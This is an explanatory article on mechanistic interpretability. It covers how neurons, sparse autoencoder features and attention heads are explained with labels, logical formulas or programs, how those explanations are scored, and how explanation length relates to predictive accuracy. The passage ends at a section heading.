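# Explanation Length and Predictive Accuracy in Interpretability

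## Explaining a network component and scoring the explanation

Engineers choose a neural network's structure, but training on data sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody specifies what any particular part is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One common approach is to write an explanation of what makes a single part respond, then measure the explanation's predictive accuracy, which is how well it predicts the part's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to write it. Longer explanations often predict better but are harder to read, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies.

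### Neurons, features and attention heads

A component is any part of a network that a researcher explains on its own. The simplest is the neuron, which uses a weighted sum of its inputs to produce one number, its activation. In an image network, a neuron produces an activation for each region of the picture. In a language model, it produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). A neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

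Neurons are hard to explain because many of them fire for several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons in an image network by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the sharing. An SAE is a small second network trained to rebuild the activations of a large one. In the notation of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), it takes the list x of activations at one layer, computes a much longer list h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), and uses h to approximate the original as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the size of the entries in h, which leaves most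 entries at zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of features active on one input. The SAEs trained for *SAEBench* have roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

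People also explain attention heads this way. For each token in a text, a head outputs weights that determine how much that token draws on each token in the text (in most language models, only itself and earlier tokens). A head's behaviour on one text is therefore a grid of numbers.

### Labels, formulas and programs

Most explanations are labels written in ordinary language. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical labels for neurons. Labels for SAE features can be much narrower. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature of Google's Gemma-2-9b model has the label "PHP code related to password hashing and verification using the bcrypt algorithm".

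Mu and Andreas used logical formulas to explain neurons in ResNet-18, an image network that recognises scenes. They used photographs whose pixels people had labelled with 1,105 concepts, such as water and blue, and counted the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations as firing. A search tried every concept, kept the ten that best matched the firing pixels, extended those with further concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, and kept the best ten again, repeating this up to a set maximum length. For unit 483, a neuron in one of the last layers, their formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which describes a brown river but not a bright blue lake.

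Thresholding a neuron's activations discards information about their size, since a pixel barely above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) makes this objection and proposes explanations that predict the size of the activation instead.

A program is the most literal format for an explanation. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that take a text and return the grid of weights a given attention head would produce. One very simple program makes every token attend only to the first token in the text. Programs that attend mainly to the first token approximate a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

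These formats differ in what they need to produce a prediction. A program runs by itself, and Hayes and colleagues could even replace real heads in the model with their programs and measure how much the model's predictions worsened. A formula needs data annotated with its concepts. A label needs a reader to decide, for example, whether a sentence about a broken lease counts as a "legal clause". Two readers may disagree, so the same label can lead to different predictions.

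### How researchers write and test a label

The reader of an explanation is usually another language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, set up the procedure that most later work follows. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe it step by step.

1. Run the network under study over a large body of text and record the component's activations. Bills and colleagues used 50,000 texts and kept the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly.
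2. Show those texts, with the activations, to a language model called the explainer, and ask it for a short label. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4.
3. Give the label and some evaluation text to another model, the simulator, which does not see the activations. It predicts them from the label.
4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

The simulator's only information about the component is the label. It cannot use anything the explainer found but left out, so the length of the label affects the score.

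Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scaled the procedure up for SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they showed the explainer model (Llama 3.1 70b) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the tokens that activated the feature highlighted, and prompted it for "a concise final description". With this setup, a million labels cost about $200. Labels written from only the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed the weaker ones, while labels written from the full range were sometimes too broad to mean much.

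The method has changed little since 2023. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which benchmarks hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang (2026) still treat it as the standard way to test whether a feature represents one concept: an explainer labels the feature, then a model judges the label on new inputs. They criticize the choice of test inputs and the averaging of scores across features.

The comparison doesn't need a simulator when the explanation is a program, because the program can be run directly. Hayes and colleagues showed a model a summary of the head's largest weights and had it write candidate programs. They ran the programs, showed the model where the best one did well and badly, and let it revise once. They kept whichever version did better on held-out text.

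### The scores

Intersection over union (IoU) is the score for formulas. It is the number of inputs on which the component fires and the explanation holds, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unit 483 fires on 100 pixels, its formula holds on 150, and both are true of 50. Then at least one is true of 200 pixels, and the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25.

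Precision and recall measure two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of inputs picked out by the explanation on which the component fires, here 50/150 = 0.33. Recall is the share of firing inputs that the explanation picks out, here 50/100 = 0.5. Neither is very informative alone. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports both for rules that predict when a feature is active, and under its conventions a rule that never predicts activity has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0. IoU can never be higher than either precision or recall, so it penalizes explanations that are too broad or too narrow.

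Attention weights are graded, so Hayes and colleagues use a graded IoU. For each pair of tokens, they compare the real weight with the predicted one, then divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of a token's attention on the first token and 0.2 on the second, and the program puts all of it on the first, the smaller weights sum to 0.8 and the larger to 1.2, so the IoU is 0.67.

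Bills and colleagues scored a label by having a simulator predict activations from it. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 0.97. With a looser label, a simulator might predict 0, 10, 10 and 0, which scores 0.46.

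Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to process every token in turn. Paulo and colleagues argue that the usual simulation tests also focus too heavily on texts where the feature fires. A typical SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the prediction task is determining whether it fires at all. They propose two tests that take less compute, each using less than a fifth of the input that simulation needs.

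In detection, the judging model reads the label and a set of texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a text as activating if the feature is above zero at any token in it, and defines the detection score as the fraction of held-out texts that the judge classifies correctly. For example, given five activating and five silent texts, a judge that identifies four of the activating texts and wrongly marks one silent text as activating classifies eight of the ten correctly, for a score of 0.8.

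Fuzzing tests the label at the level of single tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires. If five texts are marked correctly and five incorrectly, and the judge accepts all the correct ones plus two of the incorrect ones, it again gets eight out of ten right, for a score of 0.8. A label that names the right word but leaves out the context in which the feature responds to it can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

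In their paper, the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A 29-word label that begins with proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scores 0.68 and 0.56. These labels belong to different features, so the gap is not evidence that extra words lower scores, but the second label shows that a long label can be vague.

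Detection scores from different papers are hard to compare because accuracy depends on the mix of texts. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 silent texts per feature, so a judge that always answers "no" scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues use 14 texts: two with the strongest activations, two drawn with a preference for strong ones, and ten at random. If the random ones are all silent, the same judge scores 10/14, or 0.71. Using only random texts would be worse. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A purely random test set would probably contain neither, so it could not be used to check the label.

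These scores agree moderately with human judgment. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against texts, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores are less reliable for judging what a component does inside the network. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's labels predict the effect of changing a neuron's activation, and the standard scores were a poor guide to whether they did.

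### Readable or accurate

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, about a third of one percent, reached a simulation score of 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The first limitation listed in OpenAI's post on the work is that the method asked for short explanations, while a neuron's behaviour may be "impossible to describe succinctly". This may be one reason for the low scores, but the explainer may also have missed patterns that a sentence could describe, or the simulator may have predicted activations poorly from good labels. A low score alone is not enough to identify which of these is the cause.

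If short labels are the problem, longer ones could help, but with no limit on length, an explanation could get a perfect score on any of the measures above without teaching the reader anything. A table listing a neuron's activation on every possible input would do this, and so would a copy of the part of the network that computes the neuron. Bills and colleagues compared their labels with a smaller table of this kind, which stores the neuron's average activation for each token.

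Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, doubt that a component needs a succinct verbal meaning. They gave people five short texts, four of which activated the same feature, and asked for the odd one out. Without a label, people chose correctly 65% of the time across 56 features, against 20% for guessing. So people can make sense of some features from only a handful of examples. But a person who wants to check thousands of features, or tell a colleague what one of them does, still needs something shorter than the examples. Paulo and colleagues concede that current scoring methods ignore length, although they believe that shorter labels are generally more useful.

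## What counts as the length of an explanation

People usually measure an explanation's length in a unit that suits its format, such as words or tokens for a label, concepts for a formula, and lines or characters for a program. Bits and running time work for anything a computer can process. One explanation can be shorter than another by one measure and longer by a different one.

An invented neuron receives a whole number from 1 to 100 and fires if the number is prime. One explanation is the rule that the neuron fires if the number is above 1 and no smaller number except 1 divides it, which in Python is `n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))`. Another explanation lists all 25 primes, as `n in {2,3,5,...,97}`. Both explanations perfectly predict when the neuron fires.

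| Measure | Rule | List |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a label | 2 ("prime numbers") | 25 |
| Characters of Python | 41 | 77 |
| Lines of Python | 1, or 6 as an ordinary loop | 1 |
| Steps to check the number 97 | 95 divisions | 1 lookup |

The rule is shorter in words and characters. The list runs much faster, and it has fewer lines if the programmer writes the rule as a loop.

### Units that leave things out

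Mu and Andreas measure a formula's length by the number of concepts in it, so AND, OR and NOT don't count. One of their formulas, "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine", has three concepts and eight words. A made-up example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub OR bathroom", has more concepts (four) but fewer words (seven).

Their method also has an operator, NEIGHBORS, that makes formulas look shorter. They used it on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. NEIGHBORS(couch) holds if a sentence contains any of the five words closest to "couch" in a standard table of word similarities. Their formula for unit 133 joins NEIGHBORS(couch) to "inside", "home", "indoors" and "eating" with OR, which counts as five concepts but would count as nine if they wrote out the neighbours.

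A program's line count can leave out far more. Hayes and colleagues gave the language model that wrote their programs a set of ready-made helper functions and told it not to redefine them. The programs could also call spaCy, a library that analyses the grammar of a sentence. A few lines of Python can therefore run a great deal of other people's code that the line count doesn't include. Hayes and colleagues remark that many of their high-scoring programs "are not particularly complex", which is clearly true of a program that points every token at the first one but less clear for one that calls a grammar parser.

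A character count is a little harder to manipulate than a line count, since rearranging the layout barely changes it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses character counts to measure programs that predict how people and software agents behave. But like a line count, a character count leaves out the code in any libraries the program uses. When length is counted in tokens, a label with fewer words can come out longer, because a rare word such as "bcrypt" usually splits into several tokens.

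Measuring length in bits allows comparisons between explanations that use vocabularies of different sizes. The standard correction, given by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, is to multiply the number of symbols by the logarithm of the number of symbols available. Picking one concept from Mu and Andreas's list of 1,105 takes log₂(1,105) ≈ 10.1 bits. If each further concept also requires a choice between OR, AND and AND NOT, which takes another 1.6 bits, a three-concept formula takes about 33.5 bits and a ten-concept formula about 115. These totals still depend on the code, and one that used shorter strings for common concepts would give different numbers.

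### Length depends on vocabulary

One of the neurons that Mu and Andreas studied has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Cradles have bars and fire escapes have railings, and Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. Their list of concepts had no entry for vertical rails, so the search approximated the idea with objects that have them.

Adding "vertical rails" to the list would shorten the formula from 33.5 bits to 10.1 without changing the neuron. Every other concept would take about 0.001 more bits to specify, because the list would be longer. Such cases are not rare. Mu and Andreas judged that 88 of the neurons they inspected had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and for 28 of these the concepts in the formula had no obvious connection in meaning.

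Ordinary English has words for far more than 1,105 concepts, but it also has gaps. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that neural networks form concepts that people have no words for. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts, and whatever general pattern lay behind it still has no name. Without a word, they write, people would have to explain such a concept "in a paragraph or a book each time". They want researchers to coin new words.

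Hewitt and colleagues agree that a longer description in existing words could probably replace a new word, but they compare using one to talking about houses without the word "house". Every mention would be long, and nobody could build on the description to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

A short label also relies on what its reader already knows. "Vertical rails" can be two words long because the reader can supply what a rail looks like from any angle and in any material. But what the reader supplies may be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a neuron that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They expect its behaviour to differ from human ideas of sentiment in systematic ways that the familiar word hides. A longer label could list the differences if somebody had worked them out.

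### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to define length without depending on how anyone happens to write things down. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a programming language A and an object x,

K_A(x) = min{ |p| : A(p) = x },

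where |p| is the length of program p in bits and A(p) is its output.

Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, compare strings of 40 binary digits. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has a program of 26 characters. For a string with no pattern, the best program just prints it, which takes 48 characters. A third string looks random but consists of the first 40 binary digits of π after the point. Longer versions of the alternating string and the π string still have very short programs, but a person would spot the pattern only in the alternating one.

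The language still matters, but only up to a constant. Someone who has a short program for x in language A can convert it to language U by writing an interpreter for A in U and putting it in front of the program. This adds only the length of the interpreter. So K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c, where c depends on the two languages but not on x, a result known as the invariance theorem.

For large objects the constant hardly matters. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's 1965 estimate that complexities measured in different reasonable languages should differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. Explanations of neurons are much smaller. The ten-concept formula above takes about 115 bits, so a difference of hundreds of bits would be larger than the whole explanation.

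Romano and colleagues call this "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, because for any given sequence some language makes it as simple as possible. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a language by copying an existing one and adding a very short program that triggers a long one. Adding "vertical rails" to a concept list works the same way.

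No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice people use upper bounds, such as the length of the shortest known program. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a variant by Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. In the prime example, 95 divisions would add about 6.6 bits to the rule. The rule would still be shorter than the list, which is 36 characters longer, or 288 bits at 8 bits per character.

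Kolmogorov also defined a conditional version, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. This gives a rough way to describe a reader's contribution to a label. If y is everything the reader knows, the relevant length is what the explanation must add to y. This helps clarify the problem, but nobody can write down y for a real person.

### Three kinds of simplicity

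Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat length as part of the wider question of which of two explanations of a network researchers should prefer. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework draws on four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science to collect properties that, in their view, make an explanation more likely to be true. One of these virtues, fruitfulness, is the probability that the explanation assigns to data its author didn't have when writing it, which is close to predictive accuracy.

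Simplicity is another virtue, and they divide it into three measures:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits, given some background theory.
- K-complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that different forms of simplicity may rank explanations differently. Mu and Andreas's concept count is a form of parsimony, and so is L0, the number of SAE features active on an input. Parsimony is easy to compute, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one. Conciseness avoids these problems, but it requires a background theory, which must include whatever the reader already knows.

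The choice of measure also affects whether an explanation is hard to vary, another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues. They consider an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves log(accuracy) − k, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data and k is a measure of its complexity, which they leave unspecified. Suppose a researcher adds an eleventh concept to a ten-concept formula. If k counts concepts, the edit is an improvement as long as log(accuracy) rises by more than 1. If k counts bits, under the code used earlier, log(accuracy) has to rise by more than 11.7. The same extra concept could therefore be a real improvement by the first measure but an ad hoc patch by the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the right measure of simplicity as an open question for interpretability.

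### Mathematical and semantic descriptions

Lee Sharkey's *Sparsify: A Mechanistic Interpretability Research Agenda* (2024) distinguishes mathematical from semantic descriptions. A mathematical description breaks a network into objects such as neurons or features, and its length is the number of objects. A semantic description gives those objects a meaning, and its length is the number of words or concepts needed to do so.

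Reducing the number of objects in an explanation can make their labels longer, and vice versa. A neuron that fires for five unrelated concepts is a single object, but its label has to mention all five. Replacing the neurons with SAE features increases the number of objects, in the hope that each will have a short label.

A commenter named Erik questioned whether SAEs give shorter descriptions in any meaningful sense, since they have more features than the network has neurons and reproduce its behaviour imperfectly. If length means disk space, an SAE doesn't obviously help. If it means the number of features active on an input, a large enough SAE could have just one active feature on each input, which would be useless.

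Sharkey replied that an explanation should describe the network together with a dataset. If each input had its own feature, the description would grow in proportion to the dataset. A good description would be shorter because it would reuse the same features across many inputs.

Erik still wanted to know how Sharkey was measuring length, and over what class of explanations. Sharkey's answer relied on dividing the network into "parts", saying which are "active" on an input, and "compressing" the result. Erik doubted that anyone had a clear idea of what these words should mean. It seemed to him that the length would depend largely on which parts were allowed, and without a decision about that, he saw no obvious alternative to allowing arbitrary programs. Sharkey said he had no formal definition. He would like one in terms of Turing machines or Kolmogorov complexity, but wasn't used to thinking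 that way.

Erik's objection looks right, and it is closely related to the problem with the constant. Choosing which parts to allow is like choosing a programming language, and the choice can greatly affect the length of a description. Sharkey himself gives an example. A network divides its possible inputs into regions, called polytopes, and computes a simple linear function within each. Describing the network by its polytopes takes exponentially more objects than describing the same network by its neurons. The AXRP podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) discusses a later paper of his on minimising "mechanistic description length".

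### A lookup table and a one-word label

The table that Bills and colleagues compared with their labels has one entry for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and it is a good test of these definitions. As a program, it can be one line that reads a file, and it runs in one step, so it looks like an excellent explanation when measured by lines of code or running time. At 16 bits per entry, it takes about 800,000 bits. A two-part code would count all of them, because it adds the bits in an explanation to the bits needed to correct its errors. Parsimony counts one entity if the whole table is the entity, or 50,257 if each row is. The table has no semantic description.

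If the entries in a table follow a simple pattern, the table has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can generate it, even though the reader sees only numbers. Likewise, a list of primes has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as the rule that defines them, because a program can use the rule to print the list. Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't distinguish an explanation that states a pattern from one that leaves the reader to find it.

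Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a similar extreme, a record of every calculation the network performs on an input. They rate it highly on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on simplicity, because it compresses nothing.

Word count can understate the length of an explanation that uses a one-word label for a complicated concept. "Bcrypt" counts as one word both for a programmer who knows the term and for someone who might need a page on how websites store passwords to understand it.

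*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) states that a fair measure of a compressed file includes the instructions for decompressing it. Similarly, the length of a label should include the definition of any word the reader doesn't know. If a label is a single term that takes 500 words to define, and no other label uses that term, its real length is 501 words. If a hundred such labels use the term, the average is 6. New words therefore shorten explanations when many labels use them, but a separate name for every neuron saves nothing because each name needs its own definition.

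The length of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In the standard scoring procedure, the reader is a language model that probably knows what bcrypt is, so a label can score well even if it means nothing to the person who needs it. Hewitt and colleagues train new words into a language model's vocabulary, including one for whatever the model treats as a good response. Each word is a single item in a prompt, but its meaning is a list of learned numbers that the model can use and a person can't read. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), has models describe such words in ordinary language, which gives people a definition they can read and makes the length of that definition relevant again.

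## What longer formulas and programs gain

The gain from extra length is easiest to measure with logical formulas, because a researcher can run the same search on the same neuron with a limit of one, three or ten concepts and compare the scores. Mu and Andreas did this for two networks, and the scores rose with length in both. It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from describing the neuron better and how much from fitting the formula to the data.

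### From one concept to ten

Mu and Andreas's search starts with the single concepts that best match the pixels where a neuron fires. For unit 106, a neuron in the image network, the best match is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05.

Each later step joins every concept to each of the ten best formulas so far, producing about 33,000 candidates. There are about 12 billion ways to build a formula from three different concepts, so the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. It misses the best formula if the shorter formula that leads to it isn't in the top ten.

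With a limit of three concepts, the formula for unit 106 is "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", and its IoU is 0.12. With a limit of ten, the formula also includes batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings, which raises the IoU to 0.17. If each formula covers as many pixels as the neuron fires on, the neuron fires on about 21% of the pixels covered by the shorter formula and 29% of those covered by the longer one.

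The first two extra concepts raised the IoU by 0.07, and the next seven by only 0.05. But the longer formulas did correct a mistake. "Bullring" alone gives the wrong idea of the neuron, which Mu and Andreas describe as a detector of sports fields in general, except football fields. Their description is much shorter than the formula and leaves out the railings.

Across the 512 neurons in the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, an increase of 68%, and rose very little after that. By the same conversion as above, the formulas got about 11% of their pixels right with one concept and about 18% with ten. The ten-concept formulas still leave out most of what these neurons do at their highest activations. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the neuron, or concepts that nobody annotated.

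Their language network judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, or contradicts it. The concepts are mostly single words, such as "man" in the premise or "sitting" in the hypothesis. IoU was still rising as formulas grew past 30 concepts, probably partly because a neuron that responds to sentences set indoors needs a separate concept for every word that hints at being indoors, whereas one image concept such as "bathroom" covers a great variety of pixels.

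### What the extra concepts describe

Mu and Andreas inspected neurons by hand using ten-concept formulas. They judged 88 neurons (69% of the sample) meaningful. For 50 of these, the concepts in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower or different things in a bathroom. For another 28, including the vertical rails detector, the concepts had no obvious connection. The last 10 detected a narrower version of an annotated concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 31% of the sample fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

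When the concepts in a formula are clearly related, a person can replace it with a short phrase such as "sports fields", so most of the extra length makes up for a missing word. When the concepts are unrelated, no short phrase covers them, and the extra length gives information the reader would otherwise lack. For example, one neuron that pushes the network towards the answer "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, which a reader told only about clean rooms would not guess.

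When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". A neuron that fires for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a photograph blue, the answer became "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. In the language network, a neuron fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", which makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". When they changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that it contradicted the premise.

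These edits are the best evidence that the formulas help people understand the networks, because a person used a formula to predict how a network would respond to an input that wasn't in the data. But they don't count in favour of long formulas, since Mu and Andreas worked from three-concept formulas for the photographs and formulas of about five concepts for the sentences. They also chose cases that worked, and some weren't robust. The igloo edit was fairly reliable when they varied its size and position, but a similar edit, meant to turn a street into a fire escape, was less so.

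They also tested whether a neuron's IoU predicts how accurate the whole network is when that neuron fires. In the image network, higher IoU went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.31 with ten-concept formulas), and the relationship grew stronger as formulas got longer. In the language network, the correlation was negative (−0.60 with three-concept formulas) and was strongest when formulas had to be short. The language network's task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which takes more than spotting words. If a few words are enough to describe a neuron, the neuron is probably using a shortcut, and the network makes more mistakes when it fires. Short formulas were better than long ones for finding these shortcuts.

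Longer formulas also distinguish neurons better, which seems to favour length. With one concept per neuron, only 42% of the labels in the image network belonged to a single neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that neurons are specialised. But with billions of possible formulas, two neurons would rarely get the same one even if they did nearly the same thing. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" are different formulas, but both neurons presumably detect bathrooms.

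### How much of the gain is fitting

Mu and Andreas mention no separate photographs for testing the finished formulas, so their IoU scores seem to measure how well each formula fits the photographs it came from, not its predictive accuracy. On those photographs, the score cannot fall as longer formulas are allowed. According to *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021), each step of the search pools the new formulas with the shorter ones already kept, so the search returns a shorter formula if no longer one scores higher. Only the steepness of the curve is therefore informative.

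Low scores also make it easy for a new concept to qualify. Write the IoU as I/U, the pixels in the intersection divided by those in the union. Suppose that joining a concept with OR brings in i more pixels on which the neuron fires and e on which it doesn't. The IoU rises if

(I + i)/(U + e) > I/U, which is the same as i/e > I/U.

At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept improves the score even if it brings in only about one firing pixel for every 17 silent ones, meaning about 94% of the added pixels are silent. Excluding a concept with AND NOT improves the score as long as it removes fewer than one firing pixel for every 17 silent ones.

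This is still hard for common concepts to meet by chance. The neuron fires on 0.5% of pixels, so an unrelated concept would add about one pixel where it fires for every 199 where it doesn't. Concepts that appear in only a few photographs can qualify by chance more easily, because the pixels where the neuron fires come in patches, and one photograph in which it happens to fire near a rare object could be enough. With about 33,000 candidates at each step, some will qualify by luck. The railings in the formula for unit 106 may be an example, though we can't tell from the score alone.

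La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. They compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on IoU and five other measures, using the last layer of the same kind of image network. Mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, while average precision rose only from 0.15 to 0.18 and average recall from 0.14 to 0.15.

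IoU can rise this much while average precision and recall barely change because it is low whenever either one is low. For a single neuron, 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. A label with a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.02 has an IoU of 0.02, and so does one with the two values swapped. Across these two labels, precision and recall both average 0.15. If both labels instead had a precision and recall of 0.15, the averages would be the same but the IoU would be 0.08. Something like this probably happened, since precision and recall varied less between neurons with three concepts than with one. Most of the single concepts were whole scenes, such as "bathroom", which cover every pixel of a photograph and are much too broad for a neuron that fires on a small part of it. A three-concept formula can cover an area closer in size to the one where the neuron fires. This is an improvement, but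 a smaller one than a 60% rise in IoU suggests.

La Rosa and colleagues also hid everything in a photograph except the regions the formula covers, and measured how similar the neuron's activations were to those on the full photograph. Similarity was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for three-concept formulas, but varied a lot between neurons. The test favors single concepts because some of them are scenes, which cover the whole photograph, so nothing is hidden. Even so, the test provides no evidence that longer formulas better identify what the neuron responds to.

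A formula can have a high IoU without being informative. Unit 473 in Mu and Andreas's language network has an IoU of 0.586, the highest of the examples they discuss. Its formula requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of nearly every pair of sentences. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires on more than half of all inputs gets a high IoU from a formula that explains almost nothing. Mu and Andreas mark unit 473 as unclear.

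La Rosa and colleagues found the same thing in image networks. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. Mean IoU was 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest. But the formulas for the lowest range were mostly generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and many neurons had the same ones. When they ran the search on untrained networks, it returned formulas of this kind for every range. In the trained networks, they classed 93% of the formulas for the lowest range as this default type, and none for the two highest ranges. So the formulas that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations are not just an artefact of the search, even though their scores are much lower.

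Describing a neuron with five formulas of three concepts each takes 15 concepts and gives a less tidy picture than one formula does. La Rosa and colleagues judged, subjectively by their own account, that about 85% of neurons fire for unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, found 31%. A ten-concept formula with a good score can therefore still leave out most of what a neuron does.

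### Whether a better search would help

Low scores might mean that the search misses better formulas of the same length. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, tested this with an algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. For any partial formula, the algorithm computes an upper limit on the IoU that adding more concepts could reach. If that limit is below a score that another formula is certain to achieve, it drops the partial formula and every formula that extends it. On the dataset with the most overlapping concepts, the algorithm took about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as the original search.

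The original search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, all image networks. But the best formulas were only slightly better. For the neurons where the two searches disagreed, mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, and by 0.002 to 0.003 in the other two. Going from one concept to three had raised IoU by about 0.03. A better search at the same length therefore can't improve scores much, and the low scores must come from the available concepts, the length limit or the neurons themselves.

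Formulas that tie for the best score can still make different predictions. In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples, the original search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which predicts that the neuron will ignore a ball pit in a dining room. Their algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same three concepts and the same IoU but predicts that the neuron will fire. No photograph in the data contains both a ball pit and a dining room, so there is no evidence for either prediction. Longer formulas involve more combinations of concepts, and their predictions are untested for any combination that never occurs in the photographs.

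La Rosa and Gilpin also note that, as the length limit is lifted, the highest IoU their method treats as reachable tends towards 1. The true maximum is lower, because no formula of any length can separate two pixels that have the same annotations when the neuron fires on only one of them.

There is another, theoretical reason to distrust longer formulas and programs that haven't been tested on held-out data. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* looks for the shortest program that matches an agent's past behaviour, on the grounds that shorter programs should predict new behaviour better. Researchers could easily run a held-out test of formulas by searching on half of the photographs, scoring on the other half, and finding the length at which the held-out score stops rising.

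### Weighted lists of concepts

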